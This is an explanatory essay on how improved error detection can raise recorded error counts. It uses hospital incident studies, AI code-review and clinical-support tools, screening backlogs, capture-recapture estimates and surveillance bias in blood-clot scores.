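# When better error detection raises the number of recorded errors

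## Recorded errors, true errors and harm

Organisations that do careful work usually keep a list of their mistakes. Hospitals log medication errors, software teams log bugs, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) log occasions when their systems misbehave. Managers and regulators tend to treat a longer list as a sign of less safety.

A list of recorded errors can grow because people are making more mistakes or because they have got better at finding the ones they were already making. Checking tools are meant to improve detection, so a tool that works can lengthen the list while fewer mistakes cause harm. Telling these two causes apart requires a few terms.

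### Errors, harm and the amount of work

True errors are the errors that occurred, whether or not anyone noticed them. Recorded errors are those that someone noticed and entered in a log, database or report. The detection rate is the share of true errors that are recorded.

*Overview of medical errors and adverse events* takes a standard medical definition of error from the report *To Err Is Human*. An error is a planned action that fails to go as intended, or the use of a wrong plan. This includes leaving out something necessary as well as doing something wrong. The definition doesn't require injury. An adverse event is an injury that results from medical treatment. An error may or may not lead to an adverse event, and some adverse events involve no error.

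Even experienced clinicians sometimes confuse error with harm, as Griffey, Adler and colleagues warn in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (2026), a guideline for researchers who count such events. For *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (2024), by Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, observers watched staff give 5,137 doses of medicine at two Australian children's hospitals. The researchers counted 2,883 clinical errors and linked 144 of them, about one in twenty, to actual harm. A checker that caught only the other errors would raise the number of recorded errors without preventing any of that harm.

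Exposure is the amount of work in which an error could have occurred, and ignoring it distorts comparisons. In *Medication incidents in primary care medicine*, Gnädinger, Conen and colleagues (2017) analysed incidents reported by a network of Swiss doctors in 2015. General practitioners reported 194 incidents and paediatricians 3, a ratio of about 65 to 1, but the network had far more general practitioners. Per 100,000 patient contacts, the figures were 29.4 and 1.8, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

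A false alarm is a recorded error that was not an error. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, includes data on both false alarms and exposure. It announced a tool that checks proposed code changes for bugs. Before Anthropic adopted the tool, 16% of its own changes drew substantive review comments; with it, 54% do. Code output per engineer had also tripled within a year. If the number of changes tripled too, the number that drew comments rose about tenfold, with a factor of three due to volume alone. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which suggests few false alarms, although that figure excludes wrong findings that engineers ignored without marking.

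The same announcement describes a latent error, meaning an undiscovered error in finished work. While checking a change to TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, the tool found an older bug in neighbouring code that was silently wiping a store of encryption keys. A log dates such an error to the day it was found, but the mistake may have been made much earlier, when the log showed no errors.

### One record, two explanations

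Suppose staff work through 1,000 tasks without help, then another 1,000 of the same kind with a checking tool. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume there are no false alarms and staff correct every error they record before it does harm.

Suppose a team makes 100 errors without the tool and records 30 of them, so 70 go uncaught. With the tool, the team makes 80 errors and records 60, so 20 go uncaught. Recorded errors have doubled, while uncaught errors have fallen from 70 to 20.

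Now suppose the tool finds nothing the staff would have missed, and the work has got worse, perhaps because people hurry when they trust the tool to catch their mistakes. They make 200 errors, the detection rate stays at 30%, and the log again holds 60 entries. The other 140 errors go undetected, twice as many as before the staff had the tool.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Without the tool | With the tool: better detection | With the tool: worse work |
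|---|---|---|---|
| True errors | 100 | 80 | 200 |
| Detection rate | 30% | 75% | 30% |
| Recorded errors | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Uncaught errors | 70 | 20 | 140 |

Recorded errors rise from 30 to 60 in both cases, so someone with only the log couldn't tell them apart, even though the number of undetected errors differs sevenfold.

The detection rates in the example are invented but plausible. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a review of research on human error, reports that a lone software inspector finds 40% to 60% of errors and a group finds 70% to 80%. Those inspectors read every line. In ordinary work, where nobody rechecks everything, 30% is if anything too high. Westbrook, Li and colleagues audited patient records at two Sydney hospitals and found that staff had noticed about 22% of the prescribing errors likely to harm a patient (*What are incident reports telling us?*, 2015).

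### Making, finding and fixing errors

The tool in the good version of the story both prevented errors, which shortens the log, and improved detection, which lengthens it. If it had only prevented errors, staff would have made 80, recorded 24 of them at the old detection rate and missed 56. If it had only improved detection, they would have made the usual 100, recorded 75 and missed 25. A manager who chose the tool with the shorter log would wrongly pick the purely preventive one, which leaves more than twice as many errors uncaught.

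The example assumed that staff correct every error they record in time. Suppose instead that they record 60 of their 80 errors but correct only 30 in time. Then 50 errors can still cause harm. If they correct only 10, that number rises to 70, the same as before they had the tool, although the log still shows 60 entries.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) shows all of these steps in Nairobi clinics. It evaluates AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a message that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on. The researchers work for the clinic network Penda Health, Nairobi County and the AI company OpenAI. They compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians rated the documentation for both groups, so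 the outcome did not depend on how many alerts the tool had raised. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Those percentages combine errors that clinicians never made with errors they corrected after an alert. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which its initial response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the problems beforehand. Someone who saw only the drop in alerts might think the tool was becoming less useful.

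Clinicians using an earlier version of the same tool had to press a button to request advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda's reviewers found many cases in which the advice was correct but the clinician did not act on it. Setting the alert threshold too low also caused problems, because clinicians may begin to ignore alerts when too many appear. Past some point, a more sensitive detector can therefore increase the number of errors found while reducing the number fixed.

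Korom and colleagues have good evidence on errors but, so far, little on how patients fared, so it is harder to say whether fewer errors meant less harm. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A log can at least separate errors that someone caught from errors that did no harm by luck. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* describes a scheme with one category for incidents in which someone prevented harm and another for incidents that did no harm although nobody stepped in. The World Health Organization's own classification does not make this distinction. In an example of the first kind from Anthropic's announcement, the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken the login checks of a live service, and the engineer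 corrected it before it went in. The engineer said they would not have caught it alone. If more and more entries are caught errors, a growing log is much easier to read as a sign of improvement.

"Fixing" an error can also mean changing how an organisation works so that the error doesn't happen again, and recording it guarantees this even less. Investigators at the inspector general's office of the US health department followed up known cases of harm to hospitalised patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that staff investigated few of the events that hospitals recorded, and fewer still led to any improvement.

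### Noticing an error and reporting it

An error enters the record only if someone notices it and then writes it down. Li and colleagues measured both steps at the children's hospitals. Their audit of patient charts found 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors. Staff had noticed 580 of them, about a quarter, and had filed incident reports on 25.

This makes the number of recorded errors extremely sensitive to staff's reporting habits. If staff had reported another 25 of the errors they already knew about, fewer than one in twenty, the number of recorded errors would have doubled without anyone making or noticing more errors. A campaign to encourage reporting, a shorter form or a kinder manager could cause such an increase within a month.

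At the end of the Swiss study, Gnädinger and colleagues asked the doctors whether they had left out incidents that they had noticed. Of the 145 who answered, 35 said they had, citing lack of time or forgetfulness. The researchers then raised the study's incident rates by 58% to make up for missing reports. The correction relies on a guess about what answers like "seldom" and "frequently" mean in numbers, and it covers only incidents that a doctor had noticed.

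Computer security has the same two steps under other names. An organisation's logging determines which events its staff can see, and its escalation rules determine which of those become official incidents. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) covers organisations that raised their logging coverage from below 20% to above 93% during the study, so their counts before and after were in effect made with different instruments. It recommends keeping a separate tally of events that staff detected but did not escalate, and hospitals would benefit from the same tally.

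The method of counting can affect the number of recorded errors more than any other factor. *Beyond Human Error*, a review of medication errors in intensive care, cites a finding of 0.95 errors per patient per day when observers watched directly, and as few as 0.02 when researchers relied on voluntary reports. This nearly fiftyfold difference need not reflect any difference in care. Audits and observers don't find every error either. Griffey and colleagues note that reviewers who spend longer on a patient's record often find more events in it. The "true errors" in any real study are therefore an estimate, which is probably too low.

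### What follows from misreading the count

One danger is that a rise in recorded errors leads people to abandon something useful. In 2009 and 2010 the Dutch health inspectorate visited 93 homes for older people, found serious risks in how they handled medicines, and required improvements. The homes then reported an alarming rise in the share of residents with a medication incident. The inspectorate might have concluded from that figure alone that its supervision had backfired. In *Understanding the impact of supervision on reducing medication risks*, Vermeulen, Kleefstra and colleagues (2017) looked at ten of the homes. Inspectors had found a risk on 52 of 115 items in 2010 and on 20 of 115 a year later. Staff attributed the extra reports mainly to a greater willingness to report.

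The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers picked the homes for their extreme changes in reporting, two of the researchers worked for the inspectorate, and the rise in reports (2009 to 2010) came before the fall in risks (2010 to 2011). Interviewees also said that care was growing more complex, which would have produced more true errors.

Comparisons between organisations can mislead in the same way, making the more careful one look worse. Of the two Sydney hospitals, the one with more incident reports had the lower rate of errors at audit, so ranking them by reports would have put them in the wrong order. Vermeulen and colleagues cite this result as a sign that more reports mean lower risk, but two hospitals are too few to support that conclusion. Westbrook and colleagues drew the safer conclusion that the frequency of reports is no basis for comparing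 hospitals. A related problem is surveillance bias, in which recorded events differ because people looked harder in one place than another, as when some hospitals test their patients more often.

People can also use the idea that bad numbers may come from good recording as an excuse. In April 2007 a published guide showed that Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, had 27% more deaths than expected for its mix of patients. The trust set up a group to look into it, and the group put much of its effort into asking whether poor recording of clinical information explained the figure. The Healthcare Commission, the regulator at the time, opened its own investigation. Its report, *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009), found that death rates among adults admitted as emergencies were 27% to 45% higher than expected for three years running. Receptionists with no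 clinical training were making the first assessment of emergency patients, and some nurses had never learned to read the heart monitors on their ward.

The disputed figure was a death rate, not an error count, but the excuse was similar in blaming the records and defending the care. The trust's records really were poor, which helped make the excuse tempting. To look beyond them, the Healthcare Commission interviewed more than 300 people, visited the wards and read the case notes of 30 patients who had died. It also found that the trust was bad at recognising errors and reporting serious incidents, so a short incident log there would not have shown that care was safe.

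## What a count can and cannot show by itself

Four quantities determine how many errors an organisation records:

R = E × q × d + F

Here R is the number of recorded errors, E the exposure, q the number of true errors per unit of exposure, d the detection rate and F the number of false alarms. In the earlier example, the team without the tool did 1,000 tasks, made 0.1 errors per task and detected 30% of those errors, so it recorded 30.

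The log supplies only R. An organisation can often get E from its ordinary records and estimate F by rechecking a sample of entries. The error rate and the detection rate are still unknown, and the log determines only their product. For example, an error rate of 10% with a detection rate of 30% produces 30 entries per 1,000 tasks, and so does an error rate of 4% with a detection rate of 75%.

### Why more data of the same kind don't help

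US colleges have to publish the number of sexual assaults reported on their campuses each year. Between 2014 and 2018 the total grew by nearly 50%, while the number of students stayed close to 10.6 million, so either assaults had become more common or victims had become more willing to report them. Bradshaw and Blei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, explain why the reports alone can't show which happened. If assaults occur at some rate and victims report each one with some probability, the pattern of reports depends only on the rate multiplied by the probability. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the expected data the same, so more years of data wouldn't help. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves a similar result for incidents that residents report.

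Separating a change in reporting from a change in assaults requires information from outside the log. Bradshaw and Blei used a national survey that asks people about crimes, including ones they never reported to the police, and concluded that reporting rates had probably risen. That conclusion depends heavily on their assumptions. Their model lets a college's reporting rate vary from year to year several times as much as its assault rate, so it tends to attribute changes in the count to reporting. The survey's estimate of assaults on people aged 18 to 20 rose from 3.2 per thousand in 2015 to 10.1 in 2018, which suggests a real increase, although estimates for such a narrow age group are noisy.

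Knowing what else changed along with the count isn't enough either. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), a paper on tuberculosis records, warns that a statistical model can't automatically distinguish a factor that affects the true number of cases from one that affects the share reported. If a hospital logs more errors at night, tired staff may be making more of them, or staff may have more time to record them because the ward is quieter.

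### False alarms

When true errors are rare, even a good detector can produce more false alarms than real finds. The standard correction, which the researchers Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, needs two numbers: the detection rate d and the share of correct work that the detector wrongly flags, f. If q is now the share of items with an error, the detector flags d × q + f × (1 − q) of all items. Solving for q gives:

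q = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply this to 225 pregnant people in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve, or 5.3%, tested positive. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. With those rates, the formula gives a true prevalence of 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results would be false alarms. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the false-alarm rate is based on only 32 people. An organisation that rechecks only a few dozen log entries will get a similarly imprecise estimate.

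False alarms can also hide an improvement. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts the correction to AI models that grade other models' answers, and illustrates it with a grader that flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If a system got 20% of its answers wrong, this grader would flag 22% of all its answers. If developers cut the true error rate tenfold, to 2%, the flagged share would fall only by about half, to 11%, and seven in eight of those flags would be false.

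### How far better detection can raise a count

If exposure (E) and the error rate (q) stay the same and there are no false alarms, a new tool that raises the detection rate from d to d′ raises the count from E × q × d to E × q × d′, a factor of d′/d. Because d′ cannot exceed 100%, better detection alone can multiply the count by at most 1/d. For a team that initially detected 30% of its errors, the limit is about 3.3-fold.

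The share of errors a team used to catch limits how much of a rise in its log better detection can explain. Suppose a team caught 30% of its errors before it adopted a better tool, and its log then grows from 30 entries to 120. Even if the tool catches every error, better detection explains only a factor of 3.3 of that fourfold rise, so true errors must have risen by at least 20%. If the tool catches a more realistic 75%, detection explains a factor of 2.5, and true errors must have risen by 60%.

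VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, prove a more general version that allows for false alarms. Suppose something makes an outcome more common, and people also look for the outcome differently where that cause is present. Measured as ratios, the true increase is then at least the observed increase divided by the increase in the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, whichever is larger. False alarms weaken the test badly because there is no natural limit to the factor by which their rate can grow. If a detector that wrongly flags 5% of good work replaces one that flagged 0.1%, the false-alarm rate rises fiftyfold, and a fourfold rise in the count does not prove that true errors increased.

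At Anthropic, the share of code changes that drew substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted its checking tool. If better detection explains the whole rise, the earlier reviewers commented on no more than 30% of the changes that deserved it (16 divided by 54). That is believable for busy engineers, so the code may not have got worse, but these figures don't prove that it didn't.

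The limit is useful only when detection was already fairly good. Staff at the Australian children's hospitals reported 25 of 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors, about 1.1%. Better reporting alone could multiply the number of reports by 89, so hardly any rise would be large enough to prove that prescribing had got worse.

### Backlog and inflow

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that people find errors in the same period they make them. That isn't true of latent errors, because a new tool can find years of old mistakes in its first month.

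Suppose programmers introduce 50 new errors a month into a large body of code, and each month find and fix 5% of the errors it contains. When the code contains fewer than 1,000 errors, they find fewer than 50 a month and the total grows; when it contains more, the total shrinks. The total therefore settles at 1,000, and they find 50 errors a month. Then a better tool raises the monthly detection rate to 20%.

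| Month with the new tool | Backlog at start of month | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 1,000 | 50 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 850 | 170 |
| 3 | 730 | 146 |
| 6 | 496 | 99 |
| 12 | 314 | 63 |
| Eventually | 250 | 50 |

The number of errors found each month jumps from 50 to 200 and then returns to 50, although the programmers introduce 50 errors a month throughout. The lasting benefit is a backlog of 250 errors instead of 1,000, which doesn't appear in the monthly count. A manager who compared the monthly count a few years before the tool was introduced with the count a few years after would see 50 both times and might conclude that the tool had done nothing.

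A decline in quality would produce a different curve. If new errors rose to 200 a month and the detection rate stayed at 5%, the number found would climb slowly, to about 120 a month after a year, and level off near 200 without falling back. The shape of the curve therefore helps distinguish a decline in quality from better detection, which a single total can't do. It is weaker evidence when an organisation introduces a tool one department at a time or keeps upgrading it, because each step exposes a new backlog of errors and delays the fall.

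Cancer screening has produced this peak many times. According to *Complexities in the estimation of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, the first screening of women aged 50 or over picks up around three years' worth of cancers. If the first round takes two years, recorded incidence roughly doubles over those two years. Most of the extra cases are cancers found earlier than they would have been, since fewer cancers than expected then appear between screenings. *Changing Incidence and Stage Distribution of Prostate Cancer in a Lithuanian Population* describes a similar peak in the United States in the early 1990s, after doctors began using a blood test for prostate cancer. It also uses the word "backlog" for this peak.

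In practice, incidence may not fall all the way back. *Breast cancer incidence after the start of mammography screening in Denmark* gives several reasons. Women turn 50 and have their first screening, others move into the area, and some attend after skipping earlier rounds, so there is always a group with a backlog of undetected cancers. Screening also misses some cancers that a later round finds. New staff and newly acquired software would have the same effect on an error log.

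Overdiagnosis, which means finding real abnormalities that would never have caused harm, can keep the count up permanently. In the model above, every error remains until someone finds it. Suppose instead that a further 5% of the backlog disappears unnoticed each month, as happens when a company deletes old code. At the old detection rate of 5%, the backlog settles at 500 errors, and people find 25 a month. If the detection rate rises to 20%, they find 100 in the first month, and the monthly count then settles at 40. This is a permanent rise of 60%, with no change in the number of errors made. The 1/d limit applies to this lasting rise if d is the share of errors that people eventually find. That share was one half at the old detection rate, so the lasting count could at most double.

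An Italian study found more cancer in patients with immune-mediated inflammatory diseases than in a comparison group, and critics suggested that this was surveillance bias (also called detection bias), meaning that doctors had looked harder for cancer in those patients. *Reply to Gumustepe, A.; Gumustepe, E* (2026) concedes this for the first year but makes the common argument that detection bias alone would fade once doctors had worked through the backlog of undiagnosed cancers. In the fifth year, the odds of cancer were still 20% higher. The argument is sound for cancers that would eventually be found anyway, but weaker for slow or harmless ones, because closer examination can keep finding those for as long as it continues.

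### Estimating what reviewers missed

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals, estimates the number of missed errors, and therefore the detection rate, from two incomplete lists. Suppose two reviewers check the same work without conferring. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 12 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found 12 of the second reviewer's 30, or 40%. If the first reviewer also found 40% of all the errors, the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. Together the two found 58 different errors, so they both missed the other 42.

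*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, explains how the method applies to software. It shows how much the estimate depends on a few matches: with lists of 20 and 25 errors, an overlap of 4, 5 or 6 gives an estimated total of 125, 100 or 83.

The method assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose that of 100 errors, 50 are easy and each reviewer finds 70% of them, while the other 50 are hard and each reviewer finds 10%. Each reviewer finds 40 errors. About 25 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy ones, so the estimate is 40 × 40 / 25 = 64. Together the reviewers have found 55 errors, so they would believe that 9 remained when the real number was 45. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, say that software work doesn't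 fully meet the method's assumptions and that this leads to underestimates. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001), which tested the available statistical models on real inspections, found that none was accurate enough when there were too few inspectors. The method would probably work poorly with two checking tools built on the same AI model, since they are likely to miss the same errors.

Errors that neither reviewer could ever notice don't affect the lists. If the original example contained another 100 of them, the reviewers would still find 40 and 30 with 12 in common, and would still estimate 100 when the truth was 200. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show more generally that models that fit the lists equally well can give arbitrarily different totals, because each relies on an untestable assumption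 about the unseen cases. They advise publishing no estimate unless there is a good reason to believe the assumption. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) suggests the more modest goal of estimating only the number of cases whose chance of detection is above some threshold. For an error log, the estimate would cover only the errors that reviewers like these tend to find.

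Capture-recapture can also overestimate. The 1977 report notes that the finds of two people who use different techniques will overlap too little. If one looks for security holes and the other for wrong arithmetic, they will share few finds, and the formula will give a very high total. Mistakes in matching also inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that in ecology, a misread genetic sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again. A false alarm on one reviewer's list has the same effect. If 10 of the first reviewer's 40 finds were false alarms, the estimate should have been 75, not 100.

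Planting errors measures the detection rate more directly. Suppose someone inserts 20 known errors into the work, and the reviewers, who don't know where they are, find 15 of them. That suggests a detection rate of 75%. If the reviewers also found 60 real errors, the estimated total is 60 / 0.75 = 80, which leaves 20 undiscovered. Even if the planted errors perfectly imitate real ones, 20 is a small sample, so the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%, and the total from about 68 to 113.

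Planted errors are rarely perfect imitations of real ones. If the reviewers catch 75% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the 60 real errors they find are 30% of 200, and 140 remain instead of 20. The estimate can be biased in either direction. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, found that testing tools detected automatically planted bugs much more easily than real ones, whereas Andrews (2005) found that bugs planted by hand seemed harder to detect. Planted errors can also change the work being checked. In the experiment behind *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, a planted error occasionally corrected a real one.

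Planted errors don't have to match real ones exactly to track a change in detection over time. If reviewers find 30% of a fixed type of planted error one year and 60% the next, they have clearly become better at detecting errors of that type. Applying the doubling to real errors still requires assuming that detection of those errors rose in the same proportion.

### Milder cases and average severity

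Better detection usually adds minor errors to the record, because people had already noticed many of the serious ones. Suppose a log contains 20 serious errors and 10 minor ones, and after staff start using a new detection tool, the log contains 25 serious and 35 minor. The share of serious errors has fallen from 67% to 42%, although staff may be making exactly the same errors as before. An organisation can't use the lower share as proof that its work has become safer, because the share would also fall if staff made more minor errors.

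Grading errors more carefully can produce an even odder result. Surgeons who remove a lung tumour also take out nearby lymph nodes to see whether the cancer has spread. Suppose that among 100 patients, they find no spread in 80, of whom 56 survive, and some spread in 20, of whom 6 survive. The survival rates are 70% and 30%. Now suppose that a more thorough examination would have revealed spread in 20 of the first group, 10 of whom survive. Moving those 20 patients to the second group changes the rates as follows (the figures are invented):

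| | Original examination | More thorough examination |
|---|---|---|
| No spread found | 56 of 80 survive (70%) | 46 of 60 survive (77%) |
| Spread found | 6 of 20 survive (30%) | 16 of 40 survive (40%) |
| All patients | 62 of 100 survive (62%) | 62 of 100 survive (62%) |

Survival rates have improved in both groups, although no more patients have survived, because the patients who moved were worse off than the average of the group they left and better off than the average of the group they joined. Doctors call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the American humorist. *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race* quotes his joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* argues that the effect undermines some of the evidence for a surgical standard on how thoroughly to examine the nodes, because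 that evidence compares survival within each stage of cancer. Similarly, if a new tool led staff to reclassify borderline incidents in an error log from minor to serious, the rate of harm could fall in both categories without any fall in total harm.

The bottom row of the table avoids this problem because it covers everyone. The equivalent for errors is the total harm per 1,000 tasks, regardless of how many errors are recorded or how they are graded.

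Counting only events that are impossible to miss also helps. If people always detected such events, d was already 1, so the 1/d limit is 1 and better detection can't raise the count. Death is the usual choice. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (2025) states that detection bias can affect every medical outcome to some degree except death from any cause. But most deaths have nothing to do with the errors in question, so a real change in harm may be too small to see.

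The number of severe cases can be more informative than the average severity. *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) calls cancers "scrutiny-dependent" when their recorded frequency depends strongly on how hard doctors look. One example is prostate cancer, whose incidence rose dramatically in the early years of screening (Etzioni and Owens, *Learning from prostate cancer statistics*, 2025). In Lithuania, early prostate cancers became more common after screening began, while the number of advanced ones fell. If screening had only added harmless cases, the share of advanced cancers would have fallen but their number would not. The fall in number is not proof that screening worked, because better treatment or changing risks could also reduce advanced disease, but it is much better evidence than the average stage at diagnosis.

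### Falling counts

A falling count is as ambiguous as a rising one. Health services worldwide reported 7.1 million new cases of tuberculosis in 2019 and 5.8 million in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Tuberculosis notifications among children and young adolescents, 2008–2019 compared to 2020–2023, Brazil* considers two explanations. Masks and social distancing may have reduced the spread of tuberculosis, or disrupted health care may have stopped people from getting a diagnosis.

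Other measurements favoured the second explanation. *Nuances in the global impact of COVID-19 on tuberculosis control efforts* cites reports that a larger share of tests came back positive and that the cases doctors found were more severe, as one would expect if people with milder disease were staying away. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the global tuberculosis epidemic* puts deaths at 1.4 million in 2019 and 1.5 million in 2020, after a steady fall since 2005. The death figures are estimates too, and deaths can rise because patients get worse treatment as well as because they go undiagnosed. Even so, it would be hard to explain all these changes by a decline in the disease.

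Better detection can multiply a count by no more than 1/d, where d is the share of errors detected before the change, but worse detection can reduce it to zero. A large enough rise can therefore prove that people are making more errors, but no fall is large enough to prove that they are making fewer.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe in *Catching One in Five* how their company, Lumivate, tests an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, an automated check failed none, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check failed a conversation only when the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. A separate AI judge read the conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220, but nobody had connected its notes to the check. The check's detection rate for defects of this sort was therefore zero. The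 formula for correcting a count then divides zero by zero, so the count is equally consistent with every possible error rate.

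## Comparisons of hospitals that test more with hospitals that test less

Blood clots after surgery are one of the best-studied examples of surveillance bias, because some hospitals scan many of their surgical patients for clots and others scan few. A clot is an adverse event but not necessarily the result of an error, since some patients develop one despite correct care. However, the number of clots recorded, like the number of errors recorded, depends on how thoroughly a hospital looks for them.

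A deep vein thrombosis is a clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg. If part of it breaks off and lodges in the lungs, it causes a pulmonary embolism, which can be fatal. Doctors call the two conditions together venous thromboembolism. Surgery raises the risk, and hospitals try to lower it with treatments such as blood thinners.

### Silent clots and a public score

Doctors confirm most clots by imaging, typically ultrasound for the legs and CT for the lungs. Many clots cause no symptoms, so a hospital that scans only patients with a swollen leg or chest pain will miss them. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a study of injured patients given weekly ultrasound scans. Clinicians had not suspected 86% of the clots that the scans found. Scanning only on suspicion would have found the other 14%, so better detection alone could have multiplied the number of recorded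 clots by about seven (the 1/d limit).

Clots seemed a natural choice for a public score because they are serious and partly preventable. *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of payment rules by HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers, reports that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, considers clots a leading cause of preventable death after surgery. Another federal agency developed a measure of each hospital's clot rate after surgery, adjusted for its patients' risk of clots. Healio (2013) reports that many public reporting schemes then adopted the measure.

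In June 2011 Elliott Haut and Peter Pronovost, two doctors at Johns Hopkins University, warned about such scores in the medical journal *JAMA*. HealthExec's *JAMA commentary* quotes them describing surveillance bias as "a nonrandom type of information bias". Random counting mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of patients, but a hospital that scans more will find more clots every year. According to Clark (2011), *Pronovost: Surveillance Bias Threatens Quality Payment Fairness*, the two doctors worried mainly that hospitals that look harder could appear worse than their competitors and lose payments.

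### More scans, more recorded clots

Haut, Noll and Efron had already studied the effect at an urban trauma centre that adopted a written guideline in 1998 on preventing clots and scanning for them. They compared patients admitted before and after the guideline, 21,961 in total between 1995 and 2005. Per 1,000 admissions, ultrasound scans rose from 20.9 to 81.5 and recorded deep vein clots rose from 0.7 to 7.0. The true number of clots should have fallen if the guideline's preventive measures worked at all.

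The tenfold figure is uncertain, however, because a rate of 0.7 per 1,000 could be a single patient among about 1,400. Clots also rose faster than scans, which is odd if the extra scans went to patients with fewer symptoms. Perhaps the guideline led staff to scan the patients at highest risk, or perhaps clots actually became more common as well. Recorded pulmonary embolisms rose from 0.7 to 3.2 per 1,000, but the increase was not statistically significant. Comparisons between trauma centres depend less on a handful of cases, and they also show more recorded clots where staff scan more patients.

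The pattern is similar for patients with severe brain injuries. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* pools earlier research and finds clots in 5.5% of patients in four groups whose doctors scanned only when they saw a clinical reason. The rate was 15.1% in a group that had a routine ultrasound on the seventh day and 20.7% in a group that had two scans a week in intensive care. Each of the two higher rates comes from a single group, so differences between the patients may explain some of the gap.

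Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, made a much larger comparison. They used Medicare claims from 2009 and 2010 for 954,926 hospital stays for one of 11 major operations, at 2,786 hospitals. They divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned for clots. Hospitals in the lowest quarter did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000. Those in the highest quarter did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots. The clot rate, adjusted for patients' risk, rose from each group to the next.

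Bilimoria and colleagues also gave each hospital a quality score based on its size, accreditations and participation in quality initiatives, and compared it with the clot rate. Hospitals in the top quarter by this score followed the rules on preventive treatment in 95.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% in the bottom quarter. But they also recorded more clots, at 6.4 per 1,000 patients compared with 4.8. Patients who chose a hospital by its clot rate would therefore have tended to avoid the ones with better credentials.

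The quality comparison is weaker evidence than the scanning comparison. Large, heavily accredited hospitals often treat sicker patients, and statistical adjustment may not fully allow for that. The difference in preventive treatment was also too small to matter much, since raising its use from 93.3% to 95.5% would prevent only about 2% of clots even if treatment halves the risk. For many patients, treatment may reduce the risk by less than that. MDedge's *VTE rate does not accurately measure quality care* quotes an editorial by Edwin Livingston, a deputy editor of *JAMA*, who argued that the official standards relied on older guidelines that overestimated the treatment's benefits.

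Critics of the scanning result objected that insurance claims don't reliably show who had a clot or how ill the patients were. *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2014) therefore repeated the comparison at 208 hospitals, using clinical data from a national surgical registry. The analysis included more than thirty patient factors, according to *VTE No Measure for Hospital Quality*. In the quarter of hospitals that scanned least, 1.13% of patients had a clot recorded within 30 days of surgery, compared with 1.92% in the quarter that scanned most. No other hospital characteristic was significantly associated with the clot rate.

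| Recorded clots per 1,000 patients | Less scanning | More scanning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trauma centre, before and after its guideline (Haut and colleagues) | 0.7 | 7.0 | 10 |
| Severe brain injury, scans for a clinical reason or twice a week (*Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*) | 55 | 207 | 3.8 |
| 2,786 hospitals, lowest and highest quarters by scanning (Bilimoria and colleagues) | 5.0 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
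| 208 hospitals, lowest and highest quarters by scanning (Ju and colleagues) | 11.3 | 19.2 | 1.7 |

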